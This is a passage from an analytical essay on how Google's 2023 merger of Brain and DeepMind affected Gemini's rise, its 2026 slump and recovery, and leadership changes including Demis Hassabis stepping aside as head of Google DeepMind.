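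The release is weaker evidence for the merger than its timing suggests. Pichai had already assigned Dean a series of multimodal models in the April memo, and the two laboratories' leaders had been coordinating for months by then, so the new laboratory did not build a model from nothing in 230 days. Brain and DeepMind might also have finished a joint project under separate managers.

Google's new speed also caused problems. In February 2024 Gemini's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Brin conceded that the company had "definitely messed up", according to Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (2024). Hassabis did not yet run the team that turned the models into a chatbot, so the merged laboratory was only partly responsible.

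### A second consolidation

A year after the merger, Pichai told staff in a memo, *Building for our AI future*, that bringing Brain and DeepMind together had "helped accelerate our Gemini models", but he gave no figure for the time saved. The memo announced that Google was moving the model-building teams still in Google Research into Google DeepMind.

This second move was needed because the April 2023 merger had combined Google's two best-known laboratories but left other people building models elsewhere in the company. Pichai now wanted "compute-intensive model building in one place", with a single point of contact for product teams that wanted to use the results. Google Research kept computing systems, basic work on algorithms and machine learning, and applied science.

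Pichai also reversed part of the 2023 safety arrangement by moving the responsible-AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the models during development. He said Google was also standardizing the requirements an AI feature had to pass before launch. These changes partly answered the complaint that the 2023 memos had promised responsibility without describing any checks. The move also made the safety staff answerable to the people under pressure to ship.

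The laboratory's work was meanwhile shifting from research toward products. According to PYMNTS, the frustration that Bloomberg Businessweek found among staff in June 2024 was partly about guidelines that researchers felt managers had imposed on them. Two people said the pressure was causing fatigue. Hassabis called the change "an interesting learning curve for all of us". Later that year Google put the team behind the Gemini app under him, so he now oversaw both the model and the chatbot. In 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the additional post of chief AI architect at Google, responsible for building Gemini into the company's products.

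### Gemini 3 and Hassabis's explanation

Google took the lead in November 2025, about two and a half years after the merger, when its Gemini 3 model outperformed rivals. OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own, as Nolan recounted. The Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025.

Hassabis explained the recovery in several interviews early in 2026. He told Fortune (2026) in February that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, meaning attempts to build the industry's most capable models. Another Fortune (2026) article that month quoted him as saying the company was "reaping the rewards" of combining the two cultures. He gave a fuller account on a podcast that 20VC (2026) published on 7 April, summarized in The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. He said the merger had pointed talent from around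 the company in one direction and given DeepMind large-scale computing power it had previously lacked. He added that the laboratory had also had to become "scrappier" and ship things quickly.

Hassabis's point about computing power is the most useful here, because neither 2023 memo had made it explicit. He was speaking when Google's models were doing well, and he had every reason to credit the reorganization he led. But Pichai had made much the same argument in April 2024, when Google was still behind, so Hassabis didn't invent the explanation after the models succeeded. Hassabis's remarks about startup habits are harder to test, since people at a successful laboratory usually credit its culture for some of the success.

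Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, was surprised that "Google plus Demis counterpunched so effectively". Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* gives much of the credit to Google's money, which let the laboratory do expensive research without having to raise funds as OpenAI and Anthropic did. DeepMind would have had that advantage even without the merger.

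### The reversal of 2026

Google presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines by August. Google still had not released the model at the start of September. Its best available model, the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

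Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to prioritize coding. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were working on agents, models that need little supervision to carry out long tasks such as programming. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google's spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, which makes this the best-supported explanation of the slump.

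The mistake matters for the merger because Google had merged its two laboratories to compete with a rival's chatbot. The combined unit won that contest in late 2025 but fell behind in the next one. Two separate laboratories might have chosen different priorities, and one might have taken coding seriously sooner. They might equally have divided the chips between them and produced two mediocre chatbots.

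Computing power remained scarce inside the merged unit. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported for Reuters that limited capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too little computing power for areas such as coding. Four people also blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases. The laboratory was competing for chips with Google's cloud division, which needed them for paying customers. The merger had put model-building in one unit, but Google still had to decide which of the unit's projects came first and how many chips to leave for the rest of the company.

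Prominent researchers left during the slump. In one week in June, Google lost Shazeer, by then a co-leader of Gemini, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Jumper went to Anthropic. Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including frustration at being behind and the chance to get valuable shares in companies about to go public. Others resigned over an April agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Google told Axios that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people it offered AI jobs accepted. It denied that low morale was holding back its models. Both accounts may be right, since a low overall departure rate can include the loss of a few very important researchers.

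### Hassabis steps aside

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu would run the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, overseeing Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Dean would leave after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented these changes as a way to move faster, the same reason Google had given for the merger. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Brain, joined the new company, Discovery Loop.

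Reports differ on why Hassabis gave up the job. Albergotti wrote in Semafor that Hassabis had withdrawn willingly over at least a year, passing more and more of the work on Gemini and consumer products to Kavukcuoglu. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who had reported on DeepMind's bid for independence in 2021, wrote that people close to the laboratory "suspect a fallout between the top brass". The Week's *Google* excerpts her column.

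The evidence that Hassabis withdrew gradually is stronger than the evidence of a quarrel. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis began handing Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. Hassabis told staff that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Olson's sources only suspected a quarrel, and she wrote that it was unclear what had happened.

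Still, a slow handover doesn't rule out a disagreement. An earlier Reuters investigation had found that Hassabis worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. If he was losing arguments about priorities, he may also have been glad to leave the job. The handover also doesn't explain why the announcement came in August, when the flagship model was two months late. Google said that Hassabis's and Dean's moves were unconnected and did not attribute the leadership change to delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

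Whatever Hassabis's reasons, the accounts of the handover make the merger harder to judge. Alphabet had announced a laboratory under his leadership, yet he seems to have left much of the daily work on its main product to others from early on. The reshuffle also brought the laboratory further into Google. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff the next day that several nontechnical teams would move out of DeepMind and into the parent company's reporting structure, two people told Cai. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, also excerpted in The Week, was more hopeful. He argued that there had been "too many cooks in the kitchen" and that having one person in charge would help, though Google had also promised simpler decisions in 2023.

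### Back to first, then third

Two days after the announcement, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* that Google's best models were six months behind on coding and that the company might never retake the lead. Google retook the lead in less than three months. Its position on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a set of tests into one score for each model, changed quickly during 2026.

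| Date in 2026 | Google model | Standing on the index |
|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First |
| Early September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

The February result comes from *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a newsletter report on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Argon as Google's first model above its cheaper Flash class in over seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) then reported that Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on a new version of the index, though only selected users could try Carbon at that point.

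Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that it scored one point higher than Carbon but ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On a separate index of coding agents, Neon scored 59, against 58 for Fable 5.2, at less than half the cost per task. Google had closed the coding gap that its engineers were complaining about in August.

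Google had said before the reshuffle that it was already training Gemini 4, so Kavukcuoglu's promotion may not explain the recovery.

### What changed besides the merger

Google ranked first in February 2026 and tenth in early September, though its structure was much the same. The merger alone can't explain that drop, so anyone who credits it with Gemini 3 has to say why it did not prevent the trouble with Gemini 3.5 Pro. The merger may have helped throughout, and Google's priorities and its rivals' releases may have determined who was ahead in a given month. Carbon and Neon illustrate the effect of rivals' releases, since Google's score rose while its rank fell.

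Alphabet also increased its capital spending, much of it for data centers and chips. It spent $91.4 billion in 2025, and CNBC reported in August 2026 that it planned to spend $205 billion that year. An increase that large may overcome a shortage of chips whether a company has one laboratory or two. Brin was pushing staff and resources toward Gemini, and Shazeer's return in 2024 may have helped too. After ChatGPT, Google became more willing to release unfinished products, which would have sped up separate laboratories as well.

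Measuring the merger's effect would require comparing Google with a company that had the same money, people and appetite for risk but kept two laboratories, and no such company exists. OpenAI and Anthropic are poor substitutes because they never had two established laboratories to combine, and they differ from Google in almost everything else. Records of how many chips Brain and DeepMind each had in early 2023, and which projects Google stopped afterward, would be better evidence than another ranking because they would show whether the merger freed the computing power that Hassabis said two frontier projects could not share.
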